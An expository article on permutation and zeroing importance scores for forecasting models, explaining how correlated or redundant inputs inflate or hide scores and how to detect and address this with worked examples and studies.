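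In tests covering nearly 200 scenarios, Dorador reports that the method was more accurate than random shuffling in difficult settings, such as small samples and weak signals. The advantage should shrink on large test sets, where random shuffling adds little noise. A week of hourly temperatures also has no single rank, so a forecaster would have to rank the weeks by a summary such as their mean.

### Saving computation on large models

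Some models need a lot of computation to make even one forecast. *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents SATcast, which forecasts satellite images of clouds from earlier images and 13 weather variables predicted by another network. SATcast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast over many steps, running the network at each one. According to the published version, *Skillful Short‐Term Forecasting of Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model* (2026), an eight-hour forecast takes 1,200 steps and about ten minutes on one Nvidia H800 processor.

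To limit computation, Chen and colleagues shuffle each input only once per batch, using what they call a threshold-based permutation strategy. The article leaves the threshold rule to its supplement and gives no run time for the shuffling, but the forecasting time allows a rough estimate. They score 15 inputs: the satellite images, the weather variables as a group, and each weather variable separately. If they used all 512 sequences from their accuracy tests and ran them one at a time, a pass would take 85 hours. On one processor, the 16 passes for one shuffle would take 57 days, and the 151 passes for ten shuffles would take almost 18 months. Each forecast needs only 3 GB of memory, so running several at once would shorten both times.

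The importance ratio is the squared error after shuffling an input divided by the original squared error, calculated separately for each hour ahead. The satellite images matter more in the first three hours, and the weather variables gradually overtake them by the eighth. Each weather variable has a ratio below 1.1, and several are near 1.05. The published heatmaps show one ratio for each input and hour, without a spread, so the order of the variables near 1.05 is much less certain than the broad shift from images to weather.

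Diffusion models also narrow the gap between shuffling an input and refitting without it. SATcast trains on 19,904 sequences 300 times, which takes about 6 million runs of the network, or the equivalent of 18 million if each training run takes three times the computation. A pass over 512 sequences takes about 614,000 runs, because each forecast has 1,200 steps. By this rough count, training once takes as much computation as about 30 passes instead of 3,000, so shuffling an input ten times takes a third as much as refitting without it.

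Shuffling within batches avoids holding the whole test set in memory, but it limits the available replacement values. If the batches follow the calendar, a July day can only receive another July day's temperatures, and temperature will look less important than it is. Randomizing the order of the cases before batching prevents this. Batches should also be reasonably large, because in a batch of 16, one case on average keeps its own value, which lowers the score by about 6%.

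Captum can send several altered copies of a batch through the network in one call. This can shorten the run time if the processor has spare capacity, but it doesn't reduce the number of forecasts.

An analyst can save more computation by dropping most of the overlapping forecasts, since hourly forecasts add little independent information to daily ones. Keeping one forecast every 25 hours cuts computation by a factor of 25 and still includes every starting hour of the day.

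An analyst can also score groups of inputs first, then score individual channels only in the groups that matter. Suppose the 40 channels form eight groups of five, and only two groups matter. Scoring the eight groups and then the ten channels in those two takes 181 passes with ten shuffles, instead of 401. A group can score near zero because one of its channels improves the forecasts while another makes them worse, so it's worth checking a few low-scoring groups channel by channel.

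## When inputs are correlated and scores are inflated

The comparison of the two scores assumed independent inputs, but few forecasting models have them. When inputs are correlated, both shuffling and zeroing one of them can create combinations that never occur, like the night forecasts with afternoon temperatures in the earlier example. The model's errors on those combinations can make an input look far more valuable than it is.

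Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that receives a person's sex and whether they are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy input makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Shuffling can produce combinations of inputs that are impossible by definition. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes models that receive the brightness, width and length of a light flash, and a density computed from them. Shuffling any one of the four breaks the formula that connects them. A demand forecaster has the same problem if its inputs include yesterday's demand, last week's demand and the difference between the two.

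### Two neighbouring lags

Suppose a series has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and follows the rule

$$y_t = 1.805\,y_{t-1} - 0.9\,y_{t-2} + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.0185. The series rises and falls in irregular cycles of about 20 steps, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95. The model has learned both coefficients exactly. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.0185, which no forecaster can beat, while always forecasting the mean gives an error of 1.

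| What the analyst does | Rise in error | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles $y_{t-2}$ | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Zeroes $y_{t-2}$ | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Refits without $y_{t-2}$ | 0.079 | 0.098 |
| Shuffles $y_{t-1}$ | 6.52 | 6.53 |
| Zeroes $y_{t-1}$ | 3.26 | 3.28 |
| Refits without $y_{t-1}$ | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Shuffles both with the same reordering | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Zeroes both | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The earlier formulas give the single-lag scores, 2β² for shuffling and β² for zeroing. When the model is refit without $y_{t-2}$, the best forecast from the remaining lag is $0.95\,y_{t-1}$, with an error of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

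With $y_{t-2}$ shuffled, the model forecasts worse than it would by always predicting the mean, even though it still receives the correct $y_{t-1}$. A model trained on $y_{t-1}$ alone would have an error of only 0.0975. Shuffling only $y_{t-1}$ raises the error more than three times as much as shuffling both lags, although shuffling both destroys more information.

Both results make sense once the forecast is written in a different way:

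$$0.905\,y_{t-1} + 0.9\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2})$$

The model starts from the latest level and adds most of the latest change. In real data, the change has a standard deviation of 0.32. Shuffling either lag alone turns the change into the difference between two unrelated values, with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the model extends steep rises and falls that never happened. Zeroing $y_{t-2}$ makes the change equal to $y_{t-1}$, with a standard deviation of 1. Shuffling both lags together keeps each real pair intact, so the standard deviation of the change stays at 0.32.

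For example, if the last two values are 1.9 and then 2, the model forecasts 1.90. Replacing the 1.9 with zero raises the forecast to 3.61, and replacing it with −1, a value taken from another case, raises it to 4.51.

The scores also depend on how the analyst codes the history. A model that receives the latest value and the latest change, with coefficients of 0.905 and 0.9, makes exactly the same forecasts as the model that receives the two lags. Its permutation scores are 1.64 for the value and 0.16 for the change, compared with 6.52 and 1.62 for the two lags.

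### How far the altered cases lie from the data

When $y_{t-1}$ is 2, $y_{t-2}$ has a conditional mean of 1.9 and a conditional standard deviation of 0.31. Zero is therefore about six standard deviations from the mean, and real data would be that far away only about once in a billion cases. If we ignore $y_{t-1}$, however, zero is the most typical value of $y_{t-2}$.

Some zeroed cases are less extreme. If $y_{t-1}$ is 0.1, a zero for $y_{t-2}$ is plausible. The next table gives the typical distance (root mean square) from the conditional mean across all cases, in conditional standard deviations.

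| Values of $y_{t-2}$ | Typical distance | Share of cases beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Zeroed | 3.0 | 32% |
| Shuffled | 4.4 | 50% |

When zero represents the mean, zeroing moves the cases less far than permuting does, because the mean lies in the middle of the data. The distance is greatest when the series is near a peak or a trough, which are often the times forecasters care about most. If zero is not the mean, as with 0 K in a raw temperature column, zeroing would usually move the cases much further.

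The same problem arises with time-series classifiers. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* that masking part of a series often produces inputs unlike the training data, which makes the classifier's response unreliable. Using heartbeat recordings, they compare the network's internal representations of real and altered series, and find that series altered by an earlier explanation method have representations outside the range of the real ones.

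### An accurate score for the wrong question

Nothing is wrong with the model in the two-lag example. The permutation score of 1.62 correctly measures how strongly the model responds to $y_{t-2}$. It also measures how much the error would rise in practice if that one reading came from a faulty sensor and had no relation to the true value. The zeroing score of 0.81 similarly measures the rise in error if the reading were lost and filled in with the mean.

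Training a new model without $y_{t-2}$ raises the error by 0.079, about a twentieth of the permutation score and a tenth of the zeroing score. Neither score therefore measures how much a forecaster who can retrain needs this lag. The lag is still useful, because the refitted model's error is five times the original.

For a correct linear model with two inputs whose correlation is ρ, the permutation score exceeds the loss from refitting by a factor of

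$$\frac{2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The factor is 2 for independent inputs, about 10 at a correlation of 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) points out more generally that an input's permutation score need not approach zero as its correlation with another input approaches 1.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues that anyone explaining a fixed model should want a score that depends on the coefficient, because changing an input by one unit has the same effect on the forecast whatever the correlation, and because someone may later break the correlation by controlling the inputs separately. This argument is good for a retailer who sets two prices that have always moved together, but much weaker for neighbouring lags, because nobody can change one past value of demand and leave the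 next unchanged. Hooker and colleagues accept that the right measure depends on the application, but they distinguish this question from a second problem, which arises when the model has only been estimated from data.

### Networks that agree only on real data

The exact model gives sensible outputs even for impossible pairs, because the rule it learned is linear everywhere. A flexible network may not, because training constrains its output only near the pairs that occur. Elsewhere, its output depends on its design, its random starting weights and when training stopped.

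Suppose three networks have all learned the two-lag rule, but their forecasts differ when the latest change is larger than 1.2 in either direction. Real changes exceed that size about once in 7,000 steps, so the test error is practically the same for all three. Shuffling $y_{t-2}$ makes the apparent change exceed 1.2 in 40% of cases, and zeroing it does so in 23%.

| Response to a change larger than 1.2 | Error on real data | Permutation score | Zeroing score |
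|---|---|---|---|
| Treats it as 1.2 | 0.0185 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Continues the same straight line | 0.0185 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Responds twice as strongly to the excess | 0.0185 | 3.21 | 1.24 |

The permutation scores differ by a factor of 4.5, and an analyst could not determine from the test data which network is right. The zeroing scores differ by a factor of 2.3, because fewer of the zeroed cases fall where the networks disagree. The uncertainty can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

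*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that if a network gets worse when inputs are removed without retraining, the cause may be either the lost information or the unfamiliar data that replaced it. The size of the problem varies with the model. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* reports that when the fitted model extrapolates well, ordinary permutation scores closely match the ranking from the paper's own method, which avoids extrapolation. The permutation scores become less reliable when the model extrapolates poorly.

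### A simulation with ten inputs

The best-known demonstration comes from Hooker and Mentch, who first presented it in 2019 and published it with Zhou in the journal *Statistics and Computing* in 2021. It extends the simulation described earlier, in which independent inputs gave correct rankings. The outcome is

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \epsilon$$

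where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. As before, each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Eight of them are independent, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9, which means that the computer draws two correlated normal values and converts each to its percentile.

Hooker and colleagues trained random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, and linear models on 2,000 cases. They shuffled each input in the training data, ranked the inputs from 1 (least important) to 10, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions. For the forests, they also used Breiman's original method, which uses the cases left out of each tree's training sample.

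By their coefficients, the correlated inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ should tie with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ and rank below $x_9$, and in the linear models they did. The forests and networks ranked both above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, even though its coefficient is 20% larger. Scoring the forests on left-out cases did not solve the problem. In a 2026 rerun by Borgonovo and colleagues, the network's scores stayed close to those for independent inputs and only the forest's rose, so correlation does not always inflate a network's scores.

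The linear models recovered the coefficients, the standard Hooker and colleagues chose for this comparison. If inputs are instead ranked by how much information they add, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should rank lower than $x_3$, because each can largely stand in for the other. The forests and networks ranked them higher, which is wrong by both standards.

A second experiment varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000 cases, with 20 repetitions of each combination. This time $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, so they tied with $x_8$ and their correct average rank was 4. In small samples, even weak correlation made them look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, especially when the forests were scored on left-out cases. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, where the average rank never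 fell below 5.

The number of training cases near the unusual combinations probably explains this. With a correlation of 0.25, about 4 cases in 1,000 combine a value of $x_1$ from its lowest tenth with a value of $x_2$ from its highest tenth. A sample of 100 will often contain none, but a sample of 5,000 will contain roughly 20, enough for the model to learn something about that region. With a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one case in 100 million falls there, so even a sample of 5,000 will contain none. Shuffling puts about 1% of the altered cases in this region whatever the correlation.

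The simulation tested only shuffling, but zeroing would also create input combinations unlike those in the data. If $x_2$ is 0.95, setting $x_1$ to its mean of 0.5 puts it 3.4 conditional standard deviations from the value expected given $x_2$, on the underlying normal scale. A shuffled value of 0.05 would be 7.2 away. Zeroing would therefore probably cause a smaller error of the same kind.

These misrankings matter if an analyst uses the scores to choose inputs. Hooker and colleagues point out that an analyst who repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked input could keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and discard inputs that contribute more. The final model would contain similar inputs that each add little to the others.

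They also trained a random forest on real data to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it after training, but quite low when they shuffled it first and trained a new forest. The dataset also includes a "feels-like" temperature, which probably gave the new forest most of the same information. Someone selecting inputs by permutation importance might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

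### Why forests and networks go wrong

To examine the cause, Hooker and colleagues simplified the problem to two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome $y$ was $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ had no effect on it. They trained 100 forests on 200 cases each. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$. Away from the data, the predictions also changed with $x_2$, so shuffling $x_2$ gave it some importance.

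This follows from how trees make predictions. A tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. Take a case with $x_1 = x_2 = 0.1$ whose $x_2$ becomes 0.9 after a shuffle. The correct prediction is still 0.1. But there are no training cases near (0.1, 0.9), so the rectangle that covers this point must extend to cases elsewhere, which may be near (0.1, 0.1) or near (0.9, 0.9). The tree predicts about 0.1 if it uses the former and about 0.9 if it uses the latter. If the forest contained equal numbers of each kind of tree, it would predict about 0.5.

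This explains why a useless input gains importance, but not why both inputs gain it in the ten-input simulation, where their effects are equal. Hooker and colleagues suggest that the trees also split on correlated inputs more often. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise and fall together, their sum varies more (its variance is 0.32 at the correlation used here, compared with 0.17 if they are independent), so splitting on either one explains more of the outcome.

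When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the two-input problem, the networks' predictions diverged more as the inputs moved farther from the training data. They suspect that the networks oscillate there, much as a high-degree polynomial does beyond the points it was fitted to. Such errors raise the importance score even if they average zero across networks. If half the networks predict 0.5 too high for an altered case and the other half 0.5 too low, each has an extra squared error of 0.25.

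### How to detect the problem

A simple first check is to compare the error after altering an input with the error of a constant forecast on the same test days. In the two-lag example, shuffling $y_{t-2}$ gives an error of 1.64, compared with 1 for the constant forecast. A model that still has a good input should not do worse than a forecast that uses no inputs, so the result is a reason to investigate further.

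But a dominant input can produce the same result without any correlation, so the result isn't proof. In the four-case example, with its single input, the error was 10 after shuffling and 5 for a constant forecast of the mean. For a correct model with independent inputs, the squared error after a shuffle can be up to twice that of the constant forecast. If the model is also linear and zero stands for the mean, the error after zeroing can't exceed that of the constant forecast. An error clearly above these limits points to extrapolation or to a model that uses the input badly.

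By these stricter limits, $y_{t-1}$ fails both tests, with errors of 6.53 after shuffling and 3.28 after zeroing. But $y_{t-2}$ passes both even though its permutation score overstates the value of its information by a factor of 20, so passing the check is weak evidence that a score is sound.

Borgonovo and colleagues found that shuffling clearly inflated an importance score in a model of Boston-area house prices. The model was a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs, which can become very large for unusual combinations. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84.3, so the error after shuffling was more than two and a half times that of always predicting the average price. Shuffling in a way that preserved the input's relation to the others raised the error by only 0.72.

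Another check compares an input's score with the score for a group that contains it. For a correct model with independent inputs, shuffling more inputs together can lower the squared-error score only by chance. In the two-lag example, $y_{t-1}$ scores 6.52 when shuffled alone and 1.96 when shuffled together with $y_{t-2}$, so its individual score depends on breaking the pairing between the two lags.

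#### Looking at the forecasts

Shuffling an independent input doesn't change how often each combination of inputs occurs, so the overall distribution of forecasts should stay about the same even though individual forecasts change. If the distribution changes clearly, the input depends on the others and the model is responding to combinations it does not normally receive. Borgonovo and colleagues check for this by plotting the forecast distributions before and after shuffling together. In their housing example, the shuffled forecasts have a long tail of extreme values.

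For the two-lag model, the comparison looks like this:

| Inputs | Standard deviation of the forecasts | Forecasts beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.2% |
| $y_{t-2}$ zeroed | 1.81 | 10% |
| $y_{t-2}$ shuffled | 2.02 | 14% |

Zeroing results have to be interpreted slightly differently. Holding an independent input constant should make a linear model's forecasts vary less, but here they vary almost twice as much.

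Physically impossible forecasts are an even clearer warning. When Borgonovo and colleagues computed Shapley values for the housing model, which also combine inputs from different cases, the model predicted a price of −1,000 for a house worth 8.8. A demand model might similarly forecast negative demand or a load beyond the grid's capacity. This check doesn't work for random forests, because they average past outcomes and so can't forecast values outside the range of those outcomes. It can also miss a network whose forecasts level off away from the data, such as the first of the three networks above.

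#### Looking at the inputs

An analyst can measure how unusual the altered inputs are without relying on the model's output. One way is to use training data to predict the replaced input from the other inputs and record the typical size of the prediction errors. The analyst then calculates the share of altered values that lie more than three typical errors from their predictions. For the two-lag series, this share is 32% after zeroing and 50% after shuffling, as reported earlier, compared with 0.3% in the original data.

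Inputs can depend on each other without being correlated, so a table of correlations can miss the dependence. The sine and cosine of the hour have a correlation of zero over a full day, yet each determines the other up to its sign. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) includes such a pair in the simulations for its test of extrapolation in random forests, and the test detects it.

Their test measures the distance between each shuffled case and the training cases the forest uses to predict it. Shuffling even an independent input produces some distance, so they add a column of random numbers before training and use the distance after shuffling that column as a baseline. A significance test then checks whether shuffling a real input gives larger distances.

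In a simulation with eight inputs, two of them correlated, the p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent input was well above 0.5. In another simulation, six of the eight inputs formed two correlated blocks of three. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent inputs as the least important, although they ranked as the most important when the shuffling preserved the correlations. The test again gave low p-values for the correlated inputs. With a weak correlation of 0.25, the p-values were less clear, but the scores were also only slightly inflated.

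A neural network has no tree leaves, so a forecaster would need another distance, such as the distance from each altered window to the nearest training windows. But Foote and Krizanc found that their test weakened as the number of inputs rose from 10 to 250, because in many dimensions every case is far from every other. The 840 numbers in the demand model's window would cause the same problem. Comparing a few summaries, such as the mean temperature, latest temperature and latest demand, would be more informative, though it could miss an unusual pattern within the window.

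#### Comparing several trained networks

If several networks trained from different random starts are already available, the analyst can compare their forecasts on the same altered cases. If those forecasts normally differ by 20 MW but differ by 300 MW after temperature is shuffled, the data have not determined how a network should respond to the shuffled cases, and any one network's score depends partly on its starting weights. Agreement between the networks is less informative, because networks of the same design can extrapolate in the same wrong way. In the two-lag example, every correctly fitted linear model would give a score of 1.62 to a lag whose information is worth 0.079.

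## When inputs share information and importance is hidden

Correlation between inputs can also make their scores too low. If two inputs carry the same information, a network can often do without one of them because it still has the other. Each may then score close to zero even though the forecasts depend heavily on the pair.

### Two copies of one input

Suppose the outcome is y = x, where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A network receives x twice, as from the two matching weather stations described earlier, and puts a weight of w on one copy and 1 − w on the other:

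$$f = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

The copies are always equal, so the forecast is x and the error is zero for every value of w, but the importance scores depend on w. Shuffling only $x_1$ raises the squared error by 2w², and shuffling only $x_2$ raises it by 2(1 − w)². Zeroing either one instead raises it by half as much. Shuffling both together raises it by 2, and zeroing both raises it by 1.

| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Shuffle $x_1$ | Shuffle $x_2$ | Sum | Shuffle both together |
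|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.36 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and −1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

With equal weights, the single scores add up to only half the joint score. With weights of 1 and 0, the second copy looks useless, as the city reading did. The network in the last row forecasts just as well, but its single scores overstate importance instead of understating it.

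One formula covers both errors. For a correct linear model with two standardised inputs, coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and correlation ρ,

$$\text{joint score} - \text{sum of single scores} = 4\,\beta_1\beta_2\,\rho$$

when the analyst shuffles. If the inputs are positively correlated and push the forecast in the same direction, the single scores add up to too little. If they push in opposite directions, as in the two-lag example, the single scores add up to too much.

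The shortfall grows with the number of copies. If a network spreads its weight evenly over k copies, each copy's score is 2/k² and the scores add up to 2/k, while the joint score stays at 2. For 24 almost identical hourly readings, each score is about 0.0035 and the sum is 0.08.

Spreading a signal over several copies can reverse a ranking. If the network spreads a signal with a coefficient of 1 over five copies, each copy scores 0.08. An independent input with a coefficient of 0.5 scores 0.5 and ranks above all five, although the copied signal accounts for four times as much error. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) describes earlier experiments in which scores likewise depended on the size of the correlated group, and a strong correlated input did not always score higher than a weaker one.

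The scores also depend on the error measure. With absolute error and otherwise perfect forecasts, the single scores for two equally weighted copies add up to the joint score, because the error grows in proportion to the weight. If the remaining errors are normally distributed and as large as the signal, the sum falls to 61% of the joint score.

### Why scores change between training runs

When the copies are identical, the data don't determine w, so it depends partly on the random starting weights. Training adjusts each weight according to the input it multiplies, so weights on identical inputs get identical adjustments and the difference between them stays as it was at the start. For example, a linear network that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends with 0.7 and 0.3, and the permutation scores are 0.98 and 0.18. Swapping the starting weights swaps the scores. Weight decay, a common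 penalty on large weights, gradually pulls the two weights together.

Real inputs are rarely identical, but highly correlated inputs have almost the same effect. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and their true weights are both 0.5. A network that learns weights of 1 and 0 has a squared error of only 0.005, on an outcome with a variance of about 1. Both permutation scores would be 0.5 with the true weights, but in this network the first input's score is 1.99 and the second's is zero.

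Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for the existence of many different models that are equally accurate. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured it by training 100 networks in each of several settings. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data or the random dropout of units during training, one at a time or all together. For pairs of networks that predicted the same category for the same case, they compared the inputs that occlusion and three other methods ranked highest for each network.

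Apicella and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions by classifiers and found that networks with similar accuracy often had different top inputs. On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement. Scores averaged over a test set should vary less than explanations of single predictions.

Some rankings are much more stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to rank inputs in models trained with different random seeds. On data from elite leagues, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. A correlation above 0.9 still allows changes near the top of the ranking. With ten inputs, swapping the first and third gives a rank correlation of 0.95.

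An analyst with several trained networks could report the range of each input's scores across them. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that find this range across all the models in a class that perform about equally well. In the two-copy example, each copy's permutation score ranges from 0 to 2 if neither weight is negative, while the joint score is always 2. A wide range for single inputs and a narrow one for the group is good evidence that the inputs substitute for each other.

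Another option is to average across networks, but averaging their scores gives a different result from averaging their forecasts. If one network puts weights of 1 and 0 on the two copies of an input, and another puts weights of 0 and 1 on them, each copy's average score is 1. A combined model that averages the two forecasts has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so each copy scores 0.5.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue for measuring importance on the combined model. They want to estimate how important an input is in the process that generated the data, and they show that the error in these estimates depends mainly on how much worse the model is than the best possible one. Averaging the models' forecasts reduces that gap, but averaging their importance scores does not. The benefit varies between importance measures. Someone who wants to know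 what one deployed network relies on should still measure importance on that network.

### A solar forecaster with overlapping channels

*Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* gives a good example of low importance scores in a real forecaster. Its transformer and random forest predict solar proton storms 15, 30 or 60 minutes ahead from the previous 3, 6 or 12 hours of electron measurements. The random forest receives the mean, spread and slope of each channel over parts of that window.

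The basic version has ten electron channels and three flags for missing data. Many channels overlap. Four are neighbouring energy bands from one detector, and three others count all electrons above 0.6, 2 and 4 million electronvolts, so each count includes the next.

The researchers measured skill as the share of storm windows that triggered an alarm minus the share of quiet windows that did. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and random alarms score 0 on average. They used seven walk-forward folds, in which the test period always follows the training period, for each of the nine combinations of window and warning time, giving 63 folds per model. In each fold, they swapped a channel's whole series between test cases five times and divided the average loss of skill by the original skill. The published score is the median over folds.

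| Channel | Transformer | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy band | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Second band | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Third band | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 1.08 MeV channel, another instrument | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Sum over all inputs | 0.230 | 0.154 |

Shuffling every channel together would make the alarms unrelated to the storms and remove nearly all the model's skill, so the joint score should be close to 1. The scores from shuffling one channel at a time add up to only 23% and 15% of that. Shuffling the lowest energy band made no measurable difference in 25% to 32% of folds, depending on the model version. The researchers conclude that the other channels make up for the lost one.

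That is probably right, but three features of the analysis also lower the scores:

- Medians hide large losses in a minority of folds. If a channel costs 0, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.48 of the skill in four folds, the median is 0.06 and the mean is 0.15. For the lowest band, a quarter of the folds lost at least 20% to 50% of their skill, depending on the version.
- The skill measure counts only alarms. If the alarm threshold is 0.30 and shuffling lowers the predicted probability of a storm from 0.9 to 0.4, the alarm still sounds and the loss is zero.
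- In 27 of the 63 folds, the test period contained only two separate storms, so the measured loss could change only in large steps.

Retraining with two added X-ray channels lowered the transformer's score for the second energy band from 0.066 to 0.006 and the sum of its scores from 0.230 to 0.106. The X-ray channels themselves scored zero, and the median skill for each window length fell by no more than 0.04. These changes fit substitution between inputs, but the scores come from one random seed per fold, so part of the shift could be chance.

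The researchers trained 30 versions of each model on every fold, and the transformer's skill varied much more between seeds than the forest's (a typical standard deviation of 0.08 versus 0.01). Scoring several of those versions would show how much the ranking depends on the seed. Their formula also allows shuffling channels in groups, but they shuffled only single channels, so the study does not measure how much skill the overlapping bands provide together.

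### Scoring inputs in groups

Grouped permutation shuffles all the inputs in a group at once and measures the resulting rise in error for the whole group. This removes an input's substitutes along with it, provided they are all in the group. In an experiment with additive models, *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) varied the correlation between two inputs while the outcome depended on only one of them. The group's total importance stayed constant apart from random noise, and at perfect correlation each input received half of that total.

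#### Choosing the groups

Grouping inputs by physical type or by source is the easiest to explain. For example, a group can contain all wind variables or all inputs from the same weather feed. The group should include every input calculated from the same measurements, along with that input's missing-data flag.

Grouping inputs by correlation finds overlaps that aren't obvious from their names. *Permutation Importance*, a page in the manual for the Python package scikit-explain, marks pairs of inputs whose correlation exceeds a chosen threshold (0.6 in its example). But linking every pair above the threshold can make groups too large. If each hour's temperature is closely correlated with the next, a whole week can end up in one group, even if its first and last hours are only weakly correlated.

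Lagged inputs can naturally be grouped into blocks of neighbouring time steps, such as the last 24 hours. *Forecasting Geoffective Events from Solar Wind Data* (2024), which forecasts geomagnetic disturbances with a neural network, avoids fixed groups by building the absolute correlations between inputs into the shuffling. It is best to choose the method before seeing the importance scores, because an analyst can make almost any subject look important by giving it a large enough group.

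#### One reordering for the whole group

Every input in a permuted group must take its values from the same other case. Suppose a group contains the eastward wind, the northward wind and the wind speed, and one case has values of 3, 4 and 5 metres per second. If the inputs share one reordering, another case receives all three values, which remain consistent with each other. If each input is reordered separately, a case might receive 3 and 4 with a speed of 12, which is physically impossible.

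Reordering the inputs separately also changes the joint score. In the two-copy example with equal weights, the score is 1.5 instead of 2 because the two random values partly cancel. With weights of 2 and −1, it is 6.

Zeroing a group of inputs needs no reordering, but the resulting values can still contradict each other. If the wind components are (3, 4) metres per second on half the days and (−3, −4) on the others, both average zero while the speed is always 5. Setting all three standardised inputs to zero replaces each with its mean, so the model receives a wind speed of 5 metres per second with both components at zero, which is impossible.

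#### What a group score leaves out

A group score doesn't show which inputs in the group matter. It also tends to rise with the size of the group, because a larger group usually contains more information. Comparing the group score with the sum of the inputs' individual scores helps to separate the effect of group size from that of overlapping information. In a linear model with independent inputs, the group score and the sum are equal under squared error, apart from chance variation.

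Inglis, Doohan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Mycotoxin Contamination in Irish Oats Using Deep and Transfer Learning*, scored a network's inputs individually and in groups. The network predicts fungal toxins from 454 inputs, including daily rainfall, temperature and humidity for the 90 days before harvest. Seed moisture content ranked first among individual columns, raising the regression loss by 9.1%, but the histories of humidity, rainfall and temperature all ranked above it when scored as groups. Each weather history has up to 90 columns and seed moisture has one, so the change in ranking reflects both overlap between days and the greater amount of information in a group.

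Inputs outside a group can also carry the same information as the group. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained a random forest to tell galaxies, quasars and stars apart. The individual scores of three inputs describing an object's apparent size added up to 0.0007. Their joint score was 0.0021, which is three times the sum but still tiny.

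When they trained the forest without redshift, a measure of how far an object's light has shifted towards red, the same group scored 0.1422, 68 times its earlier score. The first forest had been getting from redshift most of the information that size could provide. Surface brightness, which depends partly on the same radius, was in a separate group, so 0.1422 may still understate how much the forest relied on size.

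### Rainfall in four Indian cities

*Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities* (Ghosh, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applied grouped permutation to two recurrent neural networks, FC-LSTM and ConvLSTM. Both predict the next day's monsoon rainfall on a small grid around each city from maps of the previous seven days, which they process in order. FC-LSTM flattens each map into a list of numbers, while ConvLSTM keeps it as a map and combines neighbouring cells.

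They formed six groups: past rainfall, wind, humidity, cloud cover, surface pressure and evaporation. They shuffled each group between test cases five times, keeping all seven days and all grid cells together. In a separate test, they replaced all the weather variables on one day with their training medians, which resembles zeroing. The table gives the rise in root-mean-square error for the city's average rainfall, in millimetres per day.

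| City | Network | Top group | Rise when shuffled | Rise when the latest day is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | FC-LSTM | Wind | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| Bengaluru | ConvLSTM | Wind | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Delhi | FC-LSTM | Past rainfall | 0.79 | 2.07 |
| Delhi | ConvLSTM | Past rainfall | 0.53 | 1.34 |
| Kolkata | FC-LSTM | Surface pressure | 0.57 | 1.96 |
| Kolkata | ConvLSTM | Wind | 0.45 | 1.37 |
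| Mumbai | FC-LSTM | Past rainfall | 3.60 | 7.71 |
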